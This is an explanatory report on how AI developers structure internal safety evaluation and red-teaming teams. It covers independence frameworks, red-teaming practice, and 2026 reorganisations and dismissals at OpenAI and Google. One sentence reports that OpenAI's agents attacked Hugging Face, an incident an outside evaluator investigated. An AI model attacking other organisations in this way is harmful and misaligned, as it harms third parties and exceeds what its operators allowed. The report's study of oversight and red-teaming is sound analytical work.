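# How AI developers organise internal safety evaluation and red-teaming teams, and how independent those teams are

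## What internal evaluation teams do and what independence means

Developers of advanced AI models employ an evaluation team to find out what serious harm a new model could cause and whether the protections around it hold. A separate model team trains and improves the model. Both teams work for the same company, which makes its money by releasing models, and a bad result from the evaluation team can delay or stop a release. Anyone setting up or judging an evaluation team must therefore decide how independent it should be of the model team. They must also decide how much of the evaluation procedure the company should set centrally and how much it should leave to the evaluators.

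A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially what could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. A safeguard assessment tests whether protections such as refusals, filters and access limits work. A developer's safety framework is a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities found in testing to required safeguards and company decisions.

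### One model from training to release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process that its members' internal teams typically follow. The Forum presents it as current and emerging practice, with no technical standard behind it, and its members differ in the details. The example below therefore follows an invented model through the typical steps.

Suppose a developer is partway through training a large language model and expects it to be much better at biology than the last one. The evaluation team runs capability evaluations on a copy to help determine whether the model needs heavier safeguards. Some of the questions concern laboratory protocols, because experts have identified these as the point where someone trying to make a weapon gets stuck. The team then compares the score with a threshold in the safety framework. Work continues with the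 ordinary protections unless the score is above the threshold, in which case the developer has to add safeguards and assess the remaining risk before training the model further or deploying it.

This model crosses the threshold, so engineers train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit who can use its riskier functions. A red team, whose members may or may not be the developer's own staff, then tries to get past these safeguards. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) covers six publicly reported exercises on early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The attackers included handpicked experts from inside and outside the company, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and other language models. After each successful attack, the engineers repair the weakness and return the model to the red team. The decisions at this stage are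 engineering ones about what to fix next and whether the last fix worked.

Red teaming can also start earlier, before any safeguards exist, to learn what the model will do without them. Some of the developers that Feffer and colleagues studied ran a single round, while others used the first round to choose which risks to examine more closely.

After the repairs, the evaluation team carries out the safeguard assessment, testing the protections as a whole and writing up the remaining risk. The write-up goes to whoever makes the release decision, the formal choice to deploy, delay, restrict or stop the model. According to the Forum, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on the deployment context. A weakness that a developer could accept in a release to fifty vetted customers might rule out a public launch.

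### Finding faults and measuring risk

An evaluation team finds faults so that engineers can fix them, and measures risk so that someone can decide whether to release the model. These two jobs get mixed up when the red team's attacks reappear in the safeguard assessment, sometimes word for word.

When red teamers are looking for faults to fix, one successful attack is enough. They can report the prompt that worked so that the weakness can be repaired, without knowing how common it is. To measure how well a model resists attack, evaluators also have to state what sort of attacker they had in mind, how much time and skill they spent, and how often they succeeded. If they failed to break in, that is evidence of safety only if they tried hard.

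An exercise at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the difference between finding faults and estimating risk. Feffer and colleagues report that the company published all 38,961 attacks its crowdworkers made on a model. These attacks offer many faults to fix. But the workers had limited time, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The tally of successes therefore mostly shows which attacks were easy, and harms that take patience to bring out could have gone untested.

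The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways that safety tests can mismeasure dangerous capabilities. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology more than the ability to build a weapon. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model hunts for a hidden string on a computer system, may measure puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill. A test can also be too easy to show that a model has reached a dangerous level, or so hard that a model fails it despite already being dangerous.

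Once the model team has trained on the red team's successful prompts, running them again shows only that the team fixed the model's responses to those prompts. To measure the model again, the evaluators need a held-out test, whose contents they keep from the model team so that nobody can tune the model to pass it. This secrecy conflicts with fault-finding, which works best when the evaluators share everything immediately.

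Mixing the jobs can also make people less open. Feffer and colleagues cite an argument from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. The argument isn't backed by data from AI developers, but it is plausible, because engineers who expect to be graded have a reason not to mention weak spots they already know about.

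A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings, and they found no agreement on these points in practice either. So when a developer announces that it has red-teamed a model, it is useful to ask which decision the results informed.

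### The three parts of independence

How much the model team can influence this work depends on how independent the evaluators are, and companies use the word "independent" loosely. IEEE (2005), a professional body for engineers, divided independence into three parts in an annex to standard 1012. The standard covers software verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and does what its users need.

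- **Technical independence.** The checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools. Where a second set would cost too much, they first check the shared tools for errors that could mask errors in the product.
- **Managerial independence.** Responsibility for the checking lies with a separate organisation, which chooses what to test, with which techniques and on what schedule. It sends its findings to the developers and to programme management at the same time, and needs no approval from the developers to do so.
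- **Financial independence.** Someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can divert the money when development runs late.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also judge independence on three dimensions, and describe it as the checkers' freedom to operate "without interference or restraint". They warn that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut checking when they should extend it.

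Applied to AI, independence means that the model team does not control the evaluators' methods, management or budget. The definition fits AI a little loosely, because IEEE treats the choice of techniques as managerial, while an AI evaluator would probably call it technical. It also comes from an old edition of the standard. IEEE (2025) has since published 1012-2024, and anyone writing the definition into company policy should check the wording against that edition.

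IEEE also rated five common ways of organising the work:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, typically another supplier | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Independent staff who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
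| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those building the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, sitting in on the same reviews as the builders | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The term "embedded" can be confusing because IEEE uses it for checkers who are the developer's own employees, while an embedded evaluator at an AI company is an assessor who is paid by an outside body but works inside the developer with continuing access.

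None of the five forms has only one of the three parts of independence, so this example is hypothetical. Six biologists from university laboratories join a developer. They had no hand in training the model, and they write their own test of laboratory troubleshooting and run it with their own scripts. This gives them technical independence. But their manager reports to the head of the model team, who sets the test dates, reads the results first and decides on promotions. Their computing time also comes out of the model team's allocation. Two weeks before the planned release, a late training run takes up the processors, and the biologists get through only a third of their questions. Nothing they report is false, but the person deciding on release gets an incomplete result, late, through a manager who wants to release the model.

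An evaluation team with its own director and budget can still fail if it reuses the model team's test scripts and never checks them. Any scoring error that inflated the model's scores when the model team ran the tests will also inflate the evaluation team's results.

An evaluation team at a developer falls into the "internal" row more or less by default, but it does not have to stay there, because a team can be inside the company without being under the model team. For comparison, NASA, the US space agency, has its own facility for independently checking software, and it funds and manages that work separately from the project being checked. *SWE-141*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, lists the same three parts of independence. The projects that must have independent checks include human space flight and anything with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion. However, when the central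 programme cannot afford to cover a project that qualifies, the project has to pay for the checks itself or obtain a waiver.

### Where an evaluation team falls in the three lines model

Large companies often describe risk work with the three lines model, which is maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the 2020 version, people in first-line roles deliver the product and manage its risks. People in second-line roles oversee that risk management by providing expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and checks whether the company's risk controls work.

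The IIA replaced its statement of position on the Three Lines Model on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm, Mims (2026) writes that the model keeps its core structure, and that the second line supports the first while staying organisationally separate enough to notice patterns and emerging risks.

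In the IIA's 2020 text, the lines are roles, not departments, so an evaluation team, or even one person, can hold roles in both the first and second lines. For example, a team might build a filter for dangerous biology questions and run nightly tests so that the model team can tune the model. This is first-line work because the team is designing and operating controls. If the same team tells senior managers that the model team's safety claim is not justified, it is challenging that claim, which is second-line work.

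In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks finds the same overlap in information security departments, which both run their own controls and advise and challenge everyone else. He also doubts that the updated model changes any decision a board or senior manager would make.

That seems too harsh for an AI developer. Sorting the team's tasks by line shows where it would be assessing its own work, such as the filter it built, and someone else should assess those safeguards. Under a similar IIA rule, internal auditors do not give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible. The IIA has no such rule for the second line, so a developer would have to write its own.

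In the IIA's view, second-line staff are never fully independent of management, because their work contributes to management's decisions. This is true even if they report directly to the board, as the law requires in some regulated financial institutions.

An internal evaluation team works for the developer and tests the developer's own models. A hired outside tester works for another organisation and tests the model under contract, either to apply its own methods or to fill a gap in the developer's expertise. An auditor, who may come from inside or outside the company, mainly checks whether the developer's tests and controls meet stated criteria, rather than looking for weaknesses in the model.

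### What closeness gives and what it costs

Outside evaluators are more independent than a developer's own team, but they have less access to the model. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers worked under time limits and reached the model only through its ordinary programming interface. Experts had more time, and some received versions without the safety guardrails. Attacks that use one language model against another usually required full access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. These differences affect the results. For example, an evaluator who tests a model with its refusals switched on may record that it cannot do a task when it has only refused to do it.

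Evaluators need knowledge of a system as much as access to it. The Frontier Model Forum says internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and of how the company built them. NASA advises bringing in its independent checkers early because they need time to understand a project and its risks, and it has them take part in project reviews. Evaluators gain this knowledge by being close to the model team, through access, shared work and day-to-day contact.

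The same contact exposes evaluators to the model team's goals. IEEE describes two ways this happens to internal checkers. They may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, and pressure from colleagues may affect how aggressively they test. As an example of the first, an evaluator at an AI company could accept the model team's view that no real user would phrase a request in a certain way, and drop that phrasing from the test without anyone pressuring them to. IEEE gives reasons for these effects but no measurements, and it was writing about conventional software, so their size at AI developers is an open empirical question.

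Working closely with developers reduces an evaluation team's technical independence more than its managerial or financial independence. In IEEE's integrated form, the checkers work beside the developers and review unfinished work, while an organisation outside the development group manages them and controls their budget. IEEE accepts some loss of technical independence in exchange for quick feedback. An evaluation team could work the same way, spending its days with the model team while someone else sets its priorities, pay and promotion. It would still lack a fresh viewpoint, which the developer would have to get from other people, for instance by asking evaluators who have never worked with that model team to write some of the tests.

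## Choosing where the team sits in the company

An evaluation team's position in the company determines its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its priorities, pay and promotions, and largely determines how closely evaluators work with the model team. In the summer of 2026, two large developers took opposite approaches. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its safety staff under the same executive as its researchers. Google prepared to move about 90 people who assess AI risks out of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its Gemini models, and into the division that handles lobbying. Both companies presented the change as bringing people closer together.

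A developer can put evaluators inside its research organisation, split them among specialist teams with a small group at the centre, gather them in a central safety or security group, or place them in a policy or legal division. Large companies often combine two or more of these placements.

### Inside the research organisation

One option is to have the evaluators' manager report to an executive who is also responsible for building models. That executive sets the team's priorities and makes the final decision on promotions. In return, the evaluators get better access than they would anywhere else in the company. They use the same computing systems as the model team and attend many of the same meetings. They can test an unfinished version of the model as soon as it exists, find out what went into the training data, and get a copy with refusals turned off without sending a request to another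 division.

The main argument for merging the safety team with the model's developers is that a safety team that arrives at the end of development can find problems, but only after the developers have made many of the decisions that shaped the model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* makes this argument and also gives the case against merging, which is that a separate team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make the model more capable. Once the two groups merge, it is harder to tell who would push back against a release.

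OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had announced the change to staff in a memo. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

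Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. If so, every manager above Jain, up to the chief research officer, is also responsible for research. In a memo quoted in the commentary, Chen described the growing demands on safety, writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

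Shorter release cycles strengthen the case for placing evaluators close to the teams that build the models. Suppose a developer releases a model every six weeks and its evaluators need a week to get access to each one. They lose a sixth of their potential testing time, compared with about a twenty-sixth if releases are six months apart. But with shorter cycles, the executive in charge of both groups must also choose between the schedule and the tests more often, with less slack each time.

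OpenAI had not cleanly separated builders from checkers even before the July merger. Stan lists Heidecke's responsibilities as model alignment, rule-based reward systems (which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules) and the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Because the first two shape the model, his organisation was already building some of the protections that a safeguard assessment would test. The three lines model is useful for spotting this kind of overlap between first-line and second-line work. The merger moved shared responsibility for building and checking up one level, to an executive whose responsibilities include research as a whole.

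When evaluators sit inside the research department, failures tend to go unnoticed elsewhere in the company. Suppose the evaluation lead wants ten days to test a new model and the head of the model team offers four. The vice-president they both work for, whose own goals for the year include the release date, settles on six. Her decision may be reasonable, but nobody outside the department knows that the evaluators asked for ten days, and the final report describes six days of testing as though that had been the plan. A developer that keeps evaluators inside research can reduce this problem by recording the original request and sending a copy to someone outside the department.

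Promotion decisions can cause trouble more slowly. Research organisations tend to reward new results, but much evaluation work is maintaining an old test and rerunning it with the same care on every model. An evaluator who does this well for a year may have little to show a promotion committee of people who train models. Good evaluators then have a reason to move to the model team or to spend their time on tests that would make an interesting paper.

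### Split among specialist teams with a small central group

A developer can also divide the evaluators by subject, so that biologists assess biological risks and security specialists assess cyber risks. Each group sits with engineers who work on the same subject, while a small central group sets common standards and combines the results. The specialists' priorities and promotions depend on which team employs them. They have good access within their own subject but can have poor access outside it.

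Whether OpenAI now works this way is partly in dispute. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff within existing teams took over responsibility for areas including biology and cyber. Dent (2026) covered the same report for Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Calcalist quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

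OpenAI then denied the central claim in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They all report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on August 18.

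Both sides agree that preparedness work continues and that different senior people are responsible for different risks, a division The Next Web describes as "not in dispute". They disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team. This could be little more than a disagreement over the word "team", since the "existing teams" in the newspaper's account could all belong to Jain's organisation. In that case, both descriptions of the reporting line would be accurate.

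The Next Web's original article went further, placing the judgement about critical risks with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product", which would mean that evaluators answered to product managers. But according to OpenAI's statement, the research leads report to the head of safety. The Next Web published the claim before asking OpenAI for comment and later acknowledged that it should have asked first. It left the original text unchanged beneath the update, so a reader who skips the update will get the less reliable version. OpenAI's account is also incomplete. Jain may be the head of safety, but under the July memo the safety teams report to Glaese, so the reporting line still leads to an executive who runs research.

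Whether anyone has the job of assessing all the risks together matters more in judging the arrangement. The Next Web inferred from the Financial Times report that no single team now "holds the whole picture", and OpenAI's statement neither confirms this nor rules it out. A head of safety with three research leads reporting to her has a central group only if some of her staff have time set aside to work on the combined assessment.

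Without such a group, a split team could miss a risk that spans two domains. Suppose a new model gives moderately useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The biology lead scores it just below the threshold because a novice would still need to get hold of restricted protocols. The cyber lead scores the model just below the cyber threshold because it can break into poorly defended university networks but not well-defended ones. Both scores are correct, but the restricted protocols are stored on poorly defended university networks, and neither lead had a reason to connect the two results.

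Specialist teams can also end up using different methods. The cyber group may learn that a model does far better with good tools and several attempts, while the chemistry group still asks it each question only once. Their reports then look comparable even though they aren't. A central group can prevent this by checking that each team tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and by managing the held-out tests.

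There is still a reasonable case for splitting the team. The Next Web points out that a central function can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers can get problems fixed. Many security organisations have moved towards placing specialists with engineers for that reason, according to the article. The article gives no examples or results, so this is a plausible argument about how organisations behave rather than evidence about AI developers.

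The timing of the change is weak evidence for either side. In August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra would reach the company's highest level of concern for cyber capabilities. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI moved parts of its testing into more isolated environments and considered stricter limits on access. So OpenAI could still restrict a model after the reorganisation. But The Next Web notes that the company did not say who made that decision, and people from the old team may well have done much of the work behind it.

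Frequent reorganisation causes problems whatever structure the company ends up with. The Next Web reports that Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February and ran Preparedness for around five months before moving to work on AI systems that improve themselves. It counts Preparedness as the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, after the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, though OpenAI denies dismantling Preparedness. Tom's Guide also lists the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded earlier in 2026.

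Several senior people have also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Tom's Guide cautions against assuming that they left over safety. Departures matter whatever the reason, because an evaluation team depends on people who remember why last year's test used a particular threshold and who know which engineer to ask when a result looks wrong. A new manager can inherit the documents but needs time to rebuild that knowledge.

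### In a central safety or security group

In a central group, evaluators report to a head of safety or security whose organisation serves the whole company. This manager has less reason than a research executive to care about any one release date, and is more likely to take the blame if a released model causes harm. If the group works as intended, it promotes people who find and prevent problems. However, evaluators have to ask the model team for access, and the team can be slow to reply even when nobody has refused.

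Google has used both a central group and evaluators in its research laboratory. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future*, a published note to staff, that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved into the company's central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in AI testing. Pichai said the changes would clarify responsibility and accountability at every level and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

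The note covered much more than safety, and Pichai's stated aims for the reorganisation as a whole were to simplify decisions and help people work better and faster. He saw no conflict between these aims and better testing, and for much of the work there may be none. Engineers can fix a fault more easily if evaluators find it while the model is still in training than if they find it a week before launch. But speed and better testing conflict when a test result is a reason to slow down, and the note did not cover how the company would handle that.

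By early 2026 Google's reviews were similarly divided between laboratory and company. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while products built on those models go through centralised expert risk reviews and various forums for particular kinds of application. This division makes some sense because the people in the laboratory know most about what a new model can do, but a company-wide group is more likely to notice that a feature which is harmless in a coding tool would be a problem in an app for teenagers.

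Under this arrangement, the organisation that builds the models also approves them. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities, and Google says it complements the forums that review individual launches.

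A team that serves many products can get more practice than one attached to a single model. Google reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). That figure doesn't show how many exercises found a serious fault or led to a change. Still, people who attack products that often will probably recognise patterns that a team testing four models a year would miss.

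Central groups often start testing too late. They don't hear about a model until the launch request comes in, and they test the finished version through the same interface that customers will use, when nobody has time to fix the problems they find. They also serve many teams, so urgent work on faults in popular products can displace the evaluations they were meant to protect, such as tests for catastrophic capabilities in future models. A developer can guard against these problems by reserving some of the group's staff for its most advanced models and giving them access from the start of training.

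Placing the evaluators under security rather than safety brings some useful habits. Security staff are used to keeping secrets from colleagues, which helps with held-out tests, and they expect people to attack whatever the company builds. But they also tend to focus on the risks they know. A security group could become very good at testing whether a model can break into a computer system while giving less thought to whether it encourages a distressed user to self-harm.

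### In a policy or legal division

Evaluators in a policy or legal division answer to managers who deal with governments, regulators and lawsuits, so the head of the model team does not control their priorities or promotions. The division's staff may also know better than the researchers what the company has promised in public, so they can recognise when a test result triggers one of those promises. But its managers may not be able to tell a good biology test from a poor one, and the evaluators need another part of the company to cooperate in giving them access to the model.

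In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a team of 90 people working on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the newspaper's report, which drew on an internal email and message board discussions. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studying how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the team at roughly 90 people and dated the move to early September.

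Some staff objected. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they feared that their research would become less independent and that threats would be harder to spot. They expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and thought this could stop them from asking the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

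Moving evaluators out of the model team's chain of command makes them more independent only if their new managers have less of a stake in the results. Suppose the evaluators move to a division that also handles lobbying, and they find that a new model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. Two weeks earlier, the division's lobbyists had assured legislators that the company's existing safeguards were enough. The evaluators' managers now have their own reason to hope that the finding is wrong, or at least that it isn't published until after the vote. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened at Google, but a developer that puts evaluators in such a division creates this conflict of interest and should plan for it.

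The staff were also predicting the effects of a move that had not yet happened, and people who work in a prestigious research laboratory may have other reasons to want to stay there. But they know better than anyone which conversations with the Gemini developers they rely on, and some of them asked for transfers, which suggests that they took the problem seriously.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. In a statement quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, it said that many teams across Google work on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would make them better able to inform the safety of its models and products. Pichai had wanted such teams closer to the models in 2024, but this time the company wanted them closer to one another. The staff were worried about their contact with the developers.

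A move can bring a team closer to other testers while taking it further from the people who build the models. If two groups have been running similar tests on chatbots without knowing about each other, putting them in one division should help. But a chemist who used to hear about training plans informally might no longer learn early that the next version of Gemini would be trained on a large new set of laboratory manuals. Whether Google's reassurance holds up will depend on how early the team can test unreleased models after the move, and whether it keeps its computing time and headcount. A promise made at the time of a transfer is most useful if somebody checks it again a year later, when the next budget is due.

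Some safety work stayed in the laboratory after the move. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, leads its technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). In August, Demis Hassabis stepped back from the laboratory's daily operations and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its head, reporting directly to Pichai. If the team in global affairs and the laboratory disagree about a model, the dispute may have to go to Pichai before it reaches someone in charge of both. That makes disagreements harder to hide than they would be within a single department. But few evaluators will want to take a dispute over a test schedule to the chief executive, so the developer needs a quicker way to settle routine disputes.

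Putting the team in the legal division also creates a problem with written findings. Lawyers know that a court may order the company to hand over its documents, so they may want findings to be worded more cautiously or shared with fewer people. That can be good legal advice, but it is bad for an evaluation team, whose results are useful only if the engineers can read a plain description of what went wrong.

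### Job security in any placement

Under all four placements the developer still employs the evaluators and can dismiss them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why having evaluators report to a head of safety may not be enough. The company had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers who worked on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). On October 8 they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

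Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Korbak wrote that he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety and told that the company no longer trusted him. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he was told verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was the safety concerns he had been raising for months. OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust", and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that the breach went beyond what the letter describes.

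Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers write that staff can no longer tell what is allowed. Evaluators who don't know what they may discuss with outside testers will probably discuss less than they are allowed to, and the company will lose some of the scrutiny it wanted. A developer can partly prevent this by writing down which information evaluators may share and with whom, and by requiring someone outside the team's reporting line to review any proposal to dismiss an evaluator. The review would also protect the company, which could then show that it dismissed an evaluator for leaking information and not for some other reason.

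### Comparing the placements

An organisation chart shows only part of how an evaluation team works. Someone judging the team can learn more by asking who wrote the evaluators' last performance reviews, how many days after the model team finished a version the evaluators received it, and whether anyone in the model team's chain of command could change a report before the person deciding on release read it. The answers can differ a lot between two companies that put the team in the same place on the chart.

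The table covers what the companies or the press have described about the OpenAI and Google arrangements. "Not stated" means that the company didn't mention the point in its statement or note describing the arrangement.

| Team | Placement | Reporting line | Access to the model team's work | Who receives findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety teams, since July 2026 | Inside research | Saachi Jain, then Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | Close; Brockman promises "deeper integration" | Not stated |
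| OpenAI's preparedness work, since August 2026 | Disputed: split among existing teams (Financial Times), or a continuing team with three research leads (OpenAI) | The research leads report to Jain, according to OpenAI | Probably good within each subject; arrangements across subjects not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety teams | Inside research | Shane Legg leads the teams; the head of the laboratory reports to Pichai | Same laboratory as the Gemini developers | The laboratory's Launch Review forum approves model releases; the teams' own route to it is unclear |
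| Google's Trust and Safety team, since 2024 | Central group | Its own vice-president | Not stated | Central expert reviews cover product launches; the team's part in them is unclear |
| Google's AI responsibility team of about 90, from September 2026 | Policy division | Global affairs | Staff expect less contact with Gemini developers; Google denies any effect on safety programmes | Unclear how findings will reach the Launch Review forum |

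## Deciding how much independence each judgement needs

Evaluating a model involves several kinds of judgement, and evaluators don't need the same independence from the model team for each, even if one reporting line covers them all. An evaluation team may tell an engineer that the model's refusals fail in Portuguese, and later tell the company's leaders how much the model would help someone make a toxin. Somebody also has to confirm that the team ran the tests the company had promised to run.

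### Why separate evaluators from builders

The most obvious reason for independence is conflict of interest. People with a stake in a release tend to question bad results more than good ones. In an invented example, a test flags a dangerous model 70% of the time, and the model team asks for a rerun whenever the score is over the danger threshold. Each request may be reasonable, because graders do make mistakes, but nobody asks for a rerun when the score is under the threshold. If the company accepts the second score and the two runs err independently, the dangerous model's chance of passing rises from 30% to 51% (the original 30%, plus 30% of the remaining 70%), even though everyone was honest. Someone with no stake in the release could prevent this by setting the rule for reruns before seeing any scores.

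Shared assumptions cause errors even when nobody has a motive to distort the results. IEEE's warning about this applies whoever the evaluators report to, so changing their reporting line won't help much if they studied with the model team and read the same papers.

Career pressure can affect evaluators who have no stake in the current release. An evaluator who hopes to join the model team next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and may describe a serious fault as a minor one without fully realising it.

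### What evaluators lose at a distance

Evaluators who work separately from the model team know less about what to test. Feffer and colleagues cite an argument by Bishop and others that effective red teaming requires context, knowledge and assumptions about how people will use a system. For example, an evaluator who knows that engineers trained a model to use a certain search tool will check whether the model can find dangerous protocols with it, while an evaluator who receives only a login may never think to check.

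Distant evaluators also tend to find faults later, when they are harder to fix, and to have less influence over what happens next. An engineer can ask a nearby colleague how to reproduce a fault, but a report from another division may wait until someone works out what it means.

In industrial safety, an outside assessor may see little of the work being assessed. In *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text for engineers, Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, writes that one or two people typically prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on the visit and interviews. They check only a selection of the main documents. That may be enough for a shutdown system made of certified parts, but it would be very little time to understand a new AI model.

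Independent assessors can still have full access to the work they assess. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Its final draft (IEC, 1997) requires that assessors at every level of independence have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. A developer can move its evaluators to another division without reducing their access, and any reduction would be a separate decision.

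### Whether a developer can evaluate itself

Some critics argue that separation within the company is never enough. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" and give three reasons. Developers want to launch, so they design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready instead of finding as many failures as possible. Their red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. Developers also test before release, while some harms build up over months of use.

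Only the conflict of interest depends directly on who employs the evaluators. Williams and Scurrell point out that a prompt which a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like harmless conversation to a child. That is a good reason to put child psychologists on the red team, but a developer could hire them, and an outside firm staffed by security researchers would miss the same problem. Williams and Scurrell argue that internal teams under pressure to launch have no motive to bring in such experts, but this is again an argument about incentives. The remedy for harms that build up over time is to keep testing after release, and the developer already has the usage records.

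The evidence about past failures doesn't show how much internal evaluation is worth. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 harmful incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These are failures that got through, and without a count of the faults that internal teams caught before release, nobody can work out what share the teams missed. Several of the paper's cases also involve insurers, toy makers or police forces using AI, so they reveal little about evaluation teams at the companies that train advanced models.

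To test the claim, researchers would have to compare what a developer's own evaluators find alone with what they find together with outside evaluators. Williams and Scurrell list this comparison as future work, so for now the claim rests on an argument about incentives. Outside evaluators cannot "ensure" safety either. Williams and Scurrell accept that independent evaluation does not eliminate risk, that outside evaluators who depend on developers for money have the same conflict of interest, and that formal audits can become a ritual.

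Their precedents from other industries support a more modest conclusion. Drug companies run trials of their own products, aircraft manufacturers do their own test flights, and a company's accountants prepare the books before outside auditors arrive. In each case, the outside check builds on internal work. Many people in AI seem to want something similar. Feffer and colleagues cite an early survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The case against self-evaluation therefore shows that internal teams are insufficient when a mistake could cause serious harm, not that they are useless. A developer that closed its internal team would leave outsiders with much less to check.

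### Independence and competence in internal audit

Like an evaluation team, internal auditors are paid by the company, and part of their job is to report things that managers may not want to hear. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) studied how well they do this, using a survey of 189 chief internal auditors at large US companies covering the 2009 financial year.

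The researchers estimated each audit team's competence from the average hourly rate in its budget. They measured independence by comparing the influence of the board's audit committee over the team with that of the company's management. They then tested whether these measures predicted abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are overstating profits.

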